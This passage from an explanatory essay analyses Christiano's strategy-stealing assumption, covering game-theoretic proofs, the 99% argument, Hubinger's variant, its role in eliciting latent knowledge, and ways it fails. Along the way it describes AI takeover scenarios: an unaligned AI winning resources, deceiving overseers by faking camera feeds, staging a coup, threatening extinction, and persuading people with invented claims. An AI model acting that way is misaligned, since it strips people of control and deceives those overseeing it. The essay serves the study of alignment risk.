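Suppose, for example, that four people are prospecting for minerals, and three of them form a coalition. The fourth looks for copper with probability 0.8 and lithium with probability 0.2. If the other three each choose at random with the same probabilities, each of the four can expect a quarter of the prize, and the coalition can expect three quarters, whichever mineral turns out to be valuable. The coalition doesn't need an opinion about minerals, and if the fourth person has good reasons for preferring copper, the coalition benefits from those reasons too.

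Unlike Nash's proof, this one specifies what the coalition should do, but it assumes that the coalition already knows the outsiders' policy. The coalition doesn't have to know how the outsiders' random choices turn out.

The guarantee also covers only the expected share. If the game gives the whole prize to one of 100 players at random, a group of 99 players has an expected share of 99%, but it still has a 1% chance of getting nothing.

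Taylor pointed out that the theorem is also difficult to apply because, in the real world, the best way to gather resources depends on one's circumstances. A company can't copy a rival's copper mine if it owns no land with copper. She suggested thinking of an action as a way of turning one's circumstances into a plan, so that the company would copy how the rival decides where to mine, but she didn't think it was obvious how to interpret another player's policy this way.

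### When a majority gets less than its share

A game raised in response to Taylor's post shows that a coalition with 60% of the players might not get 60% of the prize, although Theorem 2 seems to imply that it should.

Five players each choose red or blue. Every player in the larger group then pays a dollar to every player in the smaller group. If everyone chooses the same color, nobody pays.

Suppose two of the players are partners and choose different colors. If the other three choose red, red and blue, there are three reds and two blues. Each red pays $2 and each blue receives $3. The partners gain 3 − 2 = $1 between them, and the other three lose 2 + 2 − 3 = $1. The three do even worse if they all choose the same color:

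| The three players choose | Partners' total | The three players' total | The three players' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of one color and one of the other | +$1 | −$1 | 0.5 |
| All the same color | +$3 | −$3 | 0.3 |

We get the shares in the last column by giving each player 0.2 plus a tenth of their payoff in dollars, which turns the game into a unit-sum game. No one can lose more than $2, so no share is negative. The payments cancel out, so the five shares add up to 1. Three players who broke even would together get 0.6, but these three together lose at least $1, so they get at most 0.5.

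This is consistent with Theorem 2. Three fifths of the players is more than one half but less than two thirds, so the largest k that applies is 2, and the theorem guarantees only half the prize. The proof also shows what happens to the rest. Two of the three can copy the partners by choosing different colors, and each pair then gains $1, while the fifth player loses $2. The two who copied would be better off abandoning the fifth player, so a majority also needs its members to keep cooperating.

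The loss from leftover players shrinks as the majority grows. If the outsiders make up 3% of the players, k is 33, and the theorem guarantees the majority 96.97% instead of 97%. If they make up 1%, nobody is left over and the guarantee is 99%.

### Ninety-nine groups against one AI

The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence (Christiano, *The strategy-stealing assumption*, September 2019). Flexible influence means resources and power whose use people can decide later.

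He used it to fill in an argument that he credited to Taylor. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. An unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99%.
2. People can divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI.
3. Whatever strategy the AI uses, each group has an analogous strategy that would win it about as much flexible influence.
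4. Each group finds its strategy and uses it.
5. The AI and the 99 groups divide a fixed amount of influence between them.
6. People can later use their influence to get what they want.

If all six are true, people can expect about 99% of the universe's resources to go toward things they like.

The third premise is the strategy-stealing assumption. It plays the same role as symmetry in Taylor's theorem, where all the players have the same actions and get the same results from them. In the real world, the AI and the people might have quite different options, so the assumption needs an argument that those options are equally good.

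The fourth premise matters because, as in Hex, a strategy might exist without anyone knowing what it is. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai raised a version of this worry, that an unaligned AI might follow some long-term plan that people and their AI could not observe or understand. Christiano replied that he imagined the aligned AI using whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its plan, rather than watching its rival and copying it. If the unaligned AI discovered a better way to invest by running a million simulations, the aligned AI could run a million simulations too.

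This removes the need to assume, as Taylor's theorem does, that the other side's policy is known. But it works only if the aligned AI is as good at planning as the unaligned one. Christiano said that alignment is supposed to provide this. The argument therefore depends on people having a competitive alignment method and can't replace one.

The first premise puzzled Shah more. He agreed that if people had solved alignment, controlled 99% of resources and weren't fighting among themselves, they would probably keep at least 99%. But he usually worried about cases where people fail to solve alignment and deploy unaligned AI anyway, and there he expected the AI to end up with most of the resources. He could imagine the 99% case arising if people had mostly solved alignment and then someone built an unaligned AI by accident or out of malice.

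If the numbers were reversed and people had 1% of the resources, they could hope for at most about 1% of the influence by matching the AI's strategies. They might get even less, because Theorem 1 shows that a majority can sometimes take almost everything.

### Why the influence has to be flexible

An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips knows what it wants from the start, but people don't yet know what they want in the long run and may need a long time to work it out. If they had to commit now to one use of their resources, they might win 99% of the universe and later regret what they did with it.

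Suppose the AI builds factories that can make only paperclips. People would gain nothing by building the same factories, and building factories for some other single product might not help them either. They would do better to acquire land, energy and computers, which they could use for almost anything. The assumption is that they can do this without falling behind the AI.

Dai asked whether, in practice, an aligned AI would make a plan for the paperclip goal and then translate it into a plan for gaining influence, or look for influence directly. Christiano had the second in mind. The AI would look for a strategy that is good for its user. Even if it understood nothing about the user, it should do no worse than if it had looked for a strategy that helps with many different long-term goals. He described the assumption as the claim that good plans for long-term impact can be turned into plans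 for acquiring flexible influence.

This is plausible for a long competition, because an AI with almost any distant goal would also want general-purpose resources first, as the paperclip maker needs energy before it needs wire. It is less plausible near the end of the competition, when the AI can convert everything into paperclips while people are still keeping their options open.

### Which strategies people can match

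Copying works best when the strategy is to gather resources. If an unaligned AI makes money by trading shares, an aligned AI can make the same trades, which work equally well whatever the money will eventually be used for. Christiano thinks the same is true of most ways of gathering resources.

Some strategies depend on how many others share one's values, such as preferring to do business with people who want the same future. Suppose that 99 of 100 business owners have values X and one has values Y. An X owner who deals only with other X owners has 98 possible partners, while the Y owner who tries the same thing has none. Because the X owners have at least as many allies, they can copy any strategy of this kind that the Y owner uses. Christiano therefore concludes that a majority can steal strategies from a minority, but not the other way around.

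Other strategies may be impossible for an individual to copy. Christiano's example is a parliament with obscure rules, where some maneuver happens to favor one set of values. Someone with different values may have no equivalent maneuver. A large group might still be able to match the strategy by setting up another parliament whose rules favor nobody, but Christiano wasn't sure this would work.

His examples support the assumption much more strongly for economic competition than for politics. An AI seeking influence could choose whichever kind of competition suits it, so being able to match it in the stock market alone isn't very reassuring.

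### Why the weight of preferences matters

The argument also depends on the total amount of influence being roughly fixed. If the AI could gain by changing that total, matching its share would not be enough. Christiano's picture of the long-run future gives some reason to think the total won't change much.

Christiano thinks the outcome depends, roughly, on which futures are possible and how much influence the people and machines with each set of preferences have. He expects groups with different preferences to approach efficient outcomes eventually, meaning outcomes with no alternative that every group would prefer. If another arrangement would make everyone better off, they have a reason to agree to it. He admits that this isn't obvious, since bargaining can fail. If the groups do approach efficiency, the remaining question is which efficient outcome they reach.

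He also thinks our decisions have little effect on which futures are possible, because that depends mostly on distant stars that we can't yet influence. The obvious exception is that colonizing space sooner would let a civilization reach more resources. But our decisions might change the date by decades, whereas astronomical events take billions of years. If resources became unreachable at a steady rate over a billion years, a 50-year delay would lose about one part in 20 million of them.

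So unless they cause extinction, our decisions would affect the distant future mainly by changing how much weight each set of preferences carries. Today, preferences carry weight largely because the people who hold them control money and other resources. Christiano thinks these resources are what people can most easily compete for by matching an AI's strategy.

The estimate about colonization is the most convincing part of the argument, since the loss from delay would be tiny even if the estimate were far off. The claim about efficient outcomes is more doubtful, because people fight wars even though wars make almost everyone worse off, and we have no experience of bargaining between people and powerful AI.

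### A good enough approximation

Christiano thought the assumption was plausible enough to serve as a default, though he did not claim to have a clean argument for it. He thought researchers could make progress by looking for ways it might fail. He listed eleven, beginning with a failure to solve alignment, and accepted that if people found enough of them, they might stop treating it as a default.

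He also thought that a large majority would have better options than copying, such as stopping a minority from doing something harmful. If ninety-nine groups agreed to shut down the unaligned AI, they could end up with more than 99% of the influence, so the share they could get by copying its strategy may be an underestimate.

In a poll attached to the post, 23 people estimated the probability that the assumption is close enough to the truth for us to act as if it were true. Their median answer was 28%, and only four put it above 50%. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical of alignment researchers, but several of them work on the subject.

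Christiano concluded that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation for people to act as if it were true, and then consider how much risk its failures pose.

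## What strategy-stealing does in an alignment argument

Christiano worked out the strategy-stealing assumption so that he could justify an alignment scheme by arguing that, under this assumption, the AI would lead to an acceptable outcome. The assumption makes that easier to argue because the AI then needs to know much less about human values.

### Competing without a full account of human values

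An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can compare two plans by counting paperclips, but an aligned AI seems to need a full account of human values first, including whether an alien form of life would matter morally. If the aligned AI waits until somebody has worked that out, its rival may take the resources.

In the meantime, the aligned AI could gather general-purpose resources. Suppose people are equally likely to end up wanting any of ten things, and resources committed to one are useless for the other nine. An AI that committed everything now would have a one-in-ten chance of choosing the right one. Keeping its resources uncommitted would be better on average, even if it lost half of them by doing so.

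A handicap that recurs every year is much more serious than a one-time loss. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an anonymous essay, describes a hypothetical investor who starts with $100 and accidentally gives $50 to a rival firm. The rival triples its money every year, while the investor only doubles hers. Her share of their combined money falls to 40% after one year, 12% after five and less than 2% after ten. An aligned AI could lose in the same way if uncertainty about its goals made it grow more slowly than an unaligned one.

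Under the strategy-stealing assumption, there is no such handicap, and the aligned AI has a smaller job. It has to keep people safe, gather flexible influence for them, and let them decide later how to use it. Christiano calls these "lowered goalposts", and they are an important reason he thinks alignment can be solved.

The AI still has to understand people to some extent. Christiano told Dai that he was imagining a user who asks the AI to make money and ensure she stays in control of the company and its profits, or simply to acquire influence she can use to get what she wants. He was not imagining a user who asks for a car company because car companies are profitable. Christiano means control as the user would judge it on reflection, so the AI could not satisfy her request just by making her feel in control. She may be unable to check for herself whether she has control in this sense.

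### Which failure stories the assumption discards

One way to sort failure stories is to ask whether the disaster would still have happened if people had started with a complete and correct account of human values and given it to their AI. If not, the story depends on people not yet knowing what they want, and the strategy-stealing assumption may rule it out; otherwise, the assumption is unlikely to.

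| Failure story | Would a full account of human values prevent it? | Does the assumption discard it? |
|---|---|---|
| An aligned AI waits for people to decide what they want, and an unaligned AI takes most of the resources | Yes | Yes |
| An aligned AI commits its resources early to keep up, and people later regret the choice | Yes | Yes, because it could have kept up by gathering flexible influence |
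| An AI deceives its overseers and takes control of their resources | No | No |
| A safe AI plans less well than an unaligned one and loses to it | No | No, because developers still need a competitive method |

Christiano considers a failure to solve alignment the most important way the strategy-stealing assumption could be false. If every smart AI wanted paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who also wanted paperclips. Read literally, the assumption is therefore false in worlds where people can build only deceptive AI, and a researcher could use it to rule out those worlds too. But this would be circular, like assuming outright that the AI is aligned.

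Researchers can state the strategy-stealing assumption conditionally: if people have an AI that is as capable as its rivals and is trying to help them, they can gain as much flexible influence as an unaligned AI with similar resources. Researchers can then use the failure stories to test whether a training method produces such an AI.

This test does not rule out Christiano's camera story. A complete account of human values would not help the raters, because they would be applying it to a faked video.

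The other groups in the 99% argument might not help either. If one developer used the flawed algorithm and 99 groups of the same size had aligned AI, the strategy-stealing assumption would limit the loss to about 1%. But a researcher testing an algorithm has to consider what happens if everyone uses it. Every group's AI might then fake its own camera feeds, and there would be no aligned AI to compete with the misaligned ones.

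The assumption does rule out a slightly different version of this story. Suppose the cameras are accurate and the raters can see that a plan would build a thousand power stations, but they can't tell whether a civilization with that much power would turn out well. An AI that had to answer this question before building would fall behind its rivals. Under the assumption, the raters can approve the power stations as long as people will be safe and able to decide later how to use the electricity.

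The surviving stories are still hard to deal with. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about an AI's behavior can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. The agent might behave like the dishonest reporter in the diamond example. The theorem does not rule out methods that examine the AI's internal computation, or methods that work most of the time.

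Experiments have also not found a dependable way to steer models on tasks that people cannot supervise. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested techniques for this on datasets they built around three realistic difficulties. No technique reliably did well on all three.

### How *Eliciting latent knowledge* uses the assumption

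Christiano and colleagues focus on stories like the one about the cameras. They want the AI to answer questions that people already understand and that have clear answers, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They call this narrow elicitation. It does not require the AI to explain concepts that are new to people or to judge whether a future is good.

They think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough to make powerful AI safe to use, and they rely on strategy-stealing to explain why. They illustrate their larger plan with a deliberately silly example, in which the best way to train a very intelligent AI is to reward it for baking delicious cakes. Such an AI might eventually stage a coup and force people to give its cakes top marks forever. Developers would like to gain its skills without building it, so they would try to:

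1. Find instructions that would let people with AI assistants bake equally good cakes.
2. Work out how the concepts in the AI's model of the world correspond to human ones, so that people can ask, for example, whether anyone has died in a predicted future.
3. Write a procedure for scoring predicted futures.
4. Train a new AI to seek high scores.

Christiano and colleagues believe that the second step, narrow elicitation, contains much of the difficulty of the plan. That can be true only if the third step is fairly easy. They expect it to be, because its procedure would mainly check that people are safe and still have their options open, and would leave the final judgment to people in the future.

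An appendix describes how this could work. Someone considers the versions of herself who might exist tomorrow, depending on what the AI does today, and picks the one whose decisions she would trust most. She might prefer the version who had dinner to the version who went hungry. That version then picks someone to trust for the following day, and so on for a long time. The AI takes whichever action it predicts the last person in the chain would like best. Each person judges only what happens over a short period, so nobody has to evaluate the distant future today.

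Christiano and colleagues list four conditions for this to be a reasonable goal for an AI. They describe the first two as basically what Christiano has called strategy-stealing:

- It is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while the AI carries out complex plans to gain flexible influence.
- People are content for AI systems mostly to wait until future people work out what is good. Looking after people's basic needs in the meantime does not prevent the AI from acquiring resources.

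The other two conditions are that the AI and the people involved can reason at a basic level about the situation.

The first two conditions go beyond the 2019 definition, which only compares how much influence an AI and a similarly sized group of people can win. If people could match an unaligned AI only by spending a century in sealed bunkers, the 2019 assumption might still be true, but the first condition would be false.

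An obvious objection is that no AI could predict what the last person in such a long chain would think. Christiano and colleagues reply that the AI doesn't need to know the details, because it can predict that future people will be unhappy if they have lost their power, and it can seek power the way an unaligned AI would. An unaligned AI also has to think about a long chain, since it gathers resources for future copies of itself, which will gather resources for later copies. The aligned AI has the extra task of understanding what people mean by "safe" and how they want to change over time.

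They add that the aligned AI needs to plan for the far future only because it has rivals. If no AI could gain influence that far ahead, the aligned AI could concentrate on people's immediate concerns.

Without strategy-stealing, narrow elicitation would still be useful, since the owner of the vault would want to know whether the diamond was there. But the larger plan would fail at the third step. If the only way to keep up with an unaligned AI were to commit now to one kind of civilization, the scoring procedure would have to compare how good different civilizations would be. Christiano and colleagues place that question well outside the scope of narrow elicitation. Developers would then need a much more ambitious way to get knowledge out of an AI, and the second step would no longer be most of the difficulty.

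### Is it really an assumption?

Dai found the name confusing. In a comment on the 2019 post, he wrote that the word "assumption" kept making him think Christiano was taking the claim as true and deriving consequences from it. He thought Christiano was instead proposing the goal of working on whatever would make the claim true.

Dai pointed out that this goal is worth pursuing only if people can get most of what they really want by matching an unaligned AI's influence, and if it is not too hard to put them in a position to do so. Otherwise, people might do better to prevent anyone from building unaligned AI, either by coordinating governments or by gaining a large enough advantage to stop everyone else.

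Christiano replied that he did mean something one would assume for the sake of an argument, but he agreed that the research goal needed a better name. If someone finds a strategy that people cannot match, an argument that uses the assumption as a premise loses its support, while researchers who treat it as a goal have a new problem to work on.

Dai also noticed a stronger version of the claim. Christiano had discussed using a strategy-stealing assumption to argue that an AI would lead to an "OK outcome". The definition covers only influence, so this conclusion also needs the last premise of the 99% argument, that people can later use their influence to get what they want. Dai suspected that he and Christiano had both been switching between the two versions, and suggested giving them separate names.

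Even if people win their full share of influence, the stronger version could be false while the weaker version is true. For example, people might keep 99% of the world's resources and then use them to build a society they would have rejected if they had thought about it longer.

The word "stealing" causes a different confusion. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* takes it to mean copying, which would require people to first find out what the unaligned AI is doing. The essay therefore recommends interpretability research, which studies how neural networks produce their behavior, so that people can learn an AI's strategies and use them. Christiano's version does not involve copying, so it does not need this research. Dai suggested "strategy matching" as a clearer name.

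### Hubinger's version for a single AI

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger uses "strategy-stealing" for a property of one AI system or training method. In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing*, Hubinger (2020) imagines an AI that tries to do whatever Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, tells it to. Pichai wants Google to make money, but he also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in a good state. The AI is much better at making money than at achieving his other goals, because profit is easier to measure.

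Pichai might give this AI a lot of power because it is so profitable, without realizing that his other values will lose out in the long run. Even if he does realize it, competition from companies with similar AI might force him to go ahead. The AI has made some of his values much easier to act on than others, without deceiving or disobeying him.

Hubinger's earlier *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* proposes dealing with this by splitting an AI into a value-neutral part, which searches for good plans, and a value-laden part, which contains the objective. Developers would check that the objective is acceptable and that the search works equally well for different objectives. This could make an AI easier to verify and help people match an unaligned AI's strategies. But a neural network may not divide neatly into these two parts. If it learned special tricks for making money,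 for example, its skill at planning would be hard to separate from its interest in profit.

The 2020 definition avoids this difficulty by measuring only how well the AI performs. It uses an imaginary decision-maker called a quantilizer, which ranks all possible actions by how well they achieve a goal and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best 10% of actions, which is roughly like drawing ten actions at random and taking the best.

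To measure how good a model M is at achieving a goal U, find the largest fraction q* for which the quantilizer does at least as well as M. Hubinger writes "smallest", but this must be a slip, because a quantilizer improves as the fraction shrinks and there would be no smallest one. The model's optimization power, in bits, is

opt_U(M) = −log₂ q*

An AI that does as well as a random choice from the best 1/64 of actions has 6 bits, and one that matches a choice from the best millionth has about 20.

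Now let train(U) be the model that a training method produces when developers give it the goal U, and let Y be the set of goals that people might want an AI to pursue. The method is compatible with strategy-stealing if

stdev{opt_U(train(U)) : U ∈ Y}

is small. In other words, the method produces models with about the same optimization power whichever goal in Y the developers choose.

Here are two hypothetical training methods and two goals:

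| Method | Power when making money | Power when improving the world | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 bits | 6 bits | 7 bits |
| B | 6 bits | 6 bits | 0 bits |

Method A has the problem shown in the Pichai example. Method B is compatible with strategy-stealing, but it is no better than A at improving the world and much worse at making money.

As a commenter pointed out, developers would also need to adjust the measure for the length of each goal's description before comparing goals. Hubinger suggests ranking actions from a distribution in which simple policies are more common than complicated ones, and most policies that are good at achieving a goal have to contain a description of it. If one goal takes 30 more bits to describe than another, policies that achieve it may be about a billion times rarer, and an AI that is equally good at both will appear to have 30 bits more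 power when it pursues the goal with the longer description.

Hubinger thinks his version is more meaningful than the others if most of the powerful AIs are alike or if a single AI dominates. If there is only one powerful AI, people have no rival to match, but that AI could still serve some of their values at the expense of the rest.

### An argument that switches meanings

Suppose a developer argues as follows:

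1. Our training method is compatible with strategy-stealing.
2. If strategy-stealing works, people who start with 99% of the world's resources can expect to keep about 99% of the influence.
3. So people who use our method can expect to keep about 99% of the influence.

The first line uses Hubinger's meaning and the second uses Christiano's. If the developer has method B, the first line is true, but the people who use method B have only 6 bits of optimization power, whatever their goal. An unaligned AI trained with method A to make money would have 20 bits and could find profitable strategies that those people would almost never find. Its share could then grow every year, like the rival firm's.

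Even if an unaligned AI trained with method B would be just as weak, as the developer might reply, someone who wants a powerful AI has no reason to use that method. Also, two AIs with equal optimization power can gain very different amounts of influence, because Hubinger's measure deliberately ignores how hard each goal is to achieve. A plan that ranks among the best in a million for preserving a forest might earn nothing, while a plan that ranks equally high for making money could earn a fortune.

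The argument can also fail even if Christiano's assumption holds. Google's AI could match every strategy that its rivals use to gain influence and still be much better at making money than at anything else Pichai cares about. Google would then keep its share of the world's resources, but most of that share might go toward making more money.

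## How the strategy-stealing assumption can fail

An AI that wants paperclips differs from people in many ways, and any of these differences could give it a strategy that people cannot match. Christiano's 2019 post listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. Most of them break the symmetry that Taylor's theorem depends on, so it helps to sort them by how the two sides differ.

| How the AI and people differ | Failures on Christiano's list | Premise of the 99% argument most at risk |
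|---|---|---|
| Ability to build agents that share their goals | Unsolved alignment; institutions with their own aims | Each group has a strategy as good as the AI's |
| What they need, and how easily others can sway them | Human fragility; manipulation; uneven persuasion | Each group has a strategy as good as the AI's |
| Willingness to threaten or gamble | Bargaining; recklessness | The total influence is fixed |
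| Ease of working together | Coordination | People can divide into 99 groups as effective as the AI |
| What they want | Value drift; preferences about the present | Each group uses its matching strategy |

The remaining entry is that many civilizations like ours may exist in simulations, and influencing those simulations could matter. Christiano gives this possibility little thought because it does not obviously break the assumption.

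### Building agents that share one's goals

Failing to solve alignment is the most serious item on the list. It also casts doubt on the argument's starting point, since Shah doubted that people who had failed at alignment would still hold 99% of the world's resources.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* starts from the present, when people have all of the power. Assuming they want to keep it, AI can end up with all of it only if people first lose some by mistake and cannot get it back. Christiano described one such mistake in a reply to Dai and said it probably belonged on his list. Some people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time, even after researchers understand alignment.

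Suppose the owners of 30% of the world's resources do this. Even if everyone else can match whatever the AI does next, they can expect to keep only about 70%. The strategy-stealing assumption is about how well people compete with the resources they still have, so it puts no limit on this first loss.

Institutions, like AI systems, might also have goals of their own. People may find it easier to build effective institutions around some aims than others. For example, a large company can easily track its quarterly sales, but not whether its customers lead good lives. If institutions with measurable aims keep outcompeting others, society could end up pursuing what is easy to measure even though most people would prefer something else.

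Christiano considers this a real problem, but a smaller one than aligning AI, because he thinks institutions are much weaker than people. A company with 10,000 employees may be smarter than any one person, but that is mostly because its employees and shareholders cooperate with it, and it uses most of its influence to pay them wages and dividends. When a company does something antisocial, he thinks it is usually because influential people want it to make more money.

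*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions could come to depend much less on people. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well because they have needed people to function. About 60% of US GDP, for instance, goes to pay for labor. A state that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate them and give them rights.

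If AI does the work, companies no longer need employees, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies that keep strict human oversight lose to companies that give it up. The winners can then use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, which helps them replace more people.

People might not notice their share of the world's income shrinking, because they could grow richer at the same time. If they began with all of it, and their income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share would fall to 2%. In a worse scenario, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities.

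This story gives a reason to doubt that people can hold on to 99% of the world's resources, even if no AI deceives anyone or seizes power. It also weakens Christiano's reason for thinking that institutions are weak, since automation would end a company's dependence on its employees. But the company could still depend on its shareholders, and a shareholder with an aligned AI as capable as the company's managers might be able to make the company serve her.

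Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual AI systems is not enough, partly because AI labor will probably be too fast and complex for people to oversee closely. So the disagreement depends largely on how often an aligned AI has to wait for people. People whose AI can work for them at full speed may be able to match a company that has cut people out of its decisions, but they probably can't if the AI needs their approval at every step.

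*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. But workers who lost their wages, for example, might force governments to slow AI development, which would give people more time to respond.

### What people need and what can sway them

People have to be alive to enjoy a good future, and they may have to survive even to work out what a good future is. For example, "Do whatever Alice wants" is a simple goal for an AI only while Alice is there to ask. An unaligned AI's goal, such as making paperclips, need not depend on human survival. The AI could therefore gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or destroy ecosystems that people rely on.

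Christiano notes that humans might instead have the advantage, because machines depend on complex infrastructure of their own. As an extreme fallback, an aligned AI could put people in cold storage and revive them later. He thinks this could work but would almost certainly be unnecessary, and that it would make most people very unhappy.

Instead of killing Alice, someone who wants to misuse her AI can manipulate her into wanting different things. To prevent this, she could stop talking to people except under tightly controlled conditions. Christiano suspects manipulation may be a worse problem than physical fragility, because people might accept physical isolation from danger but would find it much harder to give up contact with one another.

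Persuasion may also favor some values over others. People might be easier to win over to a simple ideology, such as "maximize the complexity of the universe", than to a subtler view. Followers of the simple ideology could then gain influence through persuasion in a way others could not copy. Christiano, who credits Dai with emphasizing this problem, ranks it above both kinds of fragility because it matters even before powerful AI exists. He doesn't object to good arguments changing people's minds, but he would not trust the result if a brute-force search had found the argument.

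### How persuasive AI has become

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person, and then rated the position again. These conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

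The strongest human group consisted of 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still changed people's minds more than they did:

| Human persuaders | Change they caused, in percentage points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
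| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. In the next experiment they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. But when the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters did, its lead disappeared.

The AI's main advantage therefore seems to be how much information it can deliver. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down.

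In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more, and people who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers surveyed people again 5 to 10 months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. They also found no lasting effect on donations. The participants were paid volunteers who exchanged messages with strangers, so the results may not apply to conversations with friends or in person.

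The study makes manipulation a more realistic concern, especially if an AI can talk to the same person many times. It provides less evidence that some values are easier to spread than others, because it compares AI with people, while the strategy-stealing assumption compares an unaligned AI with an aligned one. An aligned AI could also write long messages quickly.

Honesty might still put the aligned AI at a disadvantage. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart. An honest AI could match a dishonest one as long as it had enough true claims to make, but it might run out of them, while an AI that invents claims would not.

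Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that AI companies could decide which positions their models will argue for. Some groups would then have no equivalent strategy, even if everyone had access to the same models.

### Threats and gambles

Christiano illustrates the bargaining problem by describing a world where 99% of agents have values X and 1% have values Y. The Y agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it.

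Suppose the X agents think that Y will carry out the threat with probability p. If they give in, they keep 50% of the world. If they refuse, they have a probability of 1 − p of keeping their 99%, and otherwise everyone gets nothing. They can expect to keep more by giving in if

50 > 99(1 − p)

This is true whenever p is above about 0.495. If the X agents think Y is about as likely to be serious as bluffing, they may hand over half the world.

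The X agents could make the same threat in return, but they could gain at most Y's 1% of the world, while Y could gain another 49%. They would also have to destroy their own 99% to carry out the threat, so Y would have good reason to think they were bluffing.

Taylor's theorem does not apply here, because everybody can end up with nothing. The X agents might do better if they credibly promised in advance never to give in, since Y would then gain nothing by threatening them. But if Y didn't believe them, they could lose everything by making the promise. Christiano had no strong view about how serious this problem was, but could imagine it being a big deal.

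The more cautious side can lose even if nobody makes a threat. One critic of the assumption gives an example in which at most one of two players, Ann and Bob, can win. Each gets 3 points for winning, and both get 0 if nobody wins. If Bob wins, Ann gets 2, because she much prefers that to nobody winning. If Ann wins, Bob gets 0.

Ann moves first. She can surrender, which makes Bob the winner, or press a button that gives her a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. She can also pass, which gives Bob the same three options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

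- If Bob gets a turn, he presses the button, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points is more than the 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 he would expect from passing.
- Ann expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points if she presses the button, 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 if she passes, and 2 if she surrenders.

Ann therefore surrenders, and Bob wins without taking any risk. She has every option he has, but she can't use his strategy to her advantage because she cares what happens if she loses.

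Christiano lists recklessness as one way the assumption can fail. An AI that doesn't care whether the world survives can use a productive technology that might cause extinction, while more careful agents have to avoid it. He doubts that this matters much, because he thinks causing extinction on purpose is much easier than causing it by accident. But he says this depends on the technology and that he could easily be wrong.

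Dai noticed that the list left out people who want everyone dead, for example to end suffering, and who might build an AI with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage, and that this might deserve its own entry on the list.

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Christiano's post, described a less dramatic way for a small group to benefit from other people's caution. Everyone benefits when someone reduces the risk of extinction, but a small group has less incentive to contribute. If people spend a twentieth of their resources on precautions and the AI spends nothing, the AI is as safe as they are and has a larger share of its resources left to invest.

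Competition can also use up part of the prize. Suppose two players each own half of one galaxy and race to colonize a second. They divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they spend on the race. If they spend a and b, the first player ends up with

0.5 − a + a/(a + b)

In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only their own spending, each spends 0.25, or half of what they own. They split the second galaxy equally, which they could have done without spending anything, and use up a quarter of the two galaxies' combined resources.

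A real race might waste much less. If colonists can send probes at nearly the highest possible speed for a tiny fraction of their resources, they gain little by spending more. In this example both players also lose the same amount, so people could still match an AI's share of a smaller total. The threat to destroy the world damages the argument more because it changes the shares.

### Working together

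The 99% argument works only if people can form 99 groups that are each as effective as the AI. Christiano worries that AIs may find it easier to cooperate because their goals are easier to write down. An AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples could agree on a ratio and pursue both together. People who don't yet know what they want can't make such an agreement, so they have to agree on how to govern whatever they produce together.

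Christiano again credits Dai with the objection, but doesn't expect it to be a big problem. One of his solutions is a lottery. If ten groups with equal resources pool them and choose one group at random to control the whole pool, each group has the same expected influence as before, and the winner doesn't have to negotiate with anyone. The groups could also share the proceeds equally, or give members a vote to overrule certain uses of the resources.

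A lottery preserves each group's influence only on average, and nine of the ten groups would end up with nothing. Many people would refuse to take part, especially if they feared what the winner might do. Christiano acknowledges that many of these arrangements work much better among people who trust each other or want similar things. Dai thought coordination might be hard even in the long run, particularly across cosmic distances, but he was unsure.

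### What the two sides want

Christiano describes a sixteenth-century noble with specific wishes for the distant future. The noble had no good way to bring them about, because later generations would want other things. Another noble, who wanted future generations to get their way, only had to keep civilization from doing anything rash.

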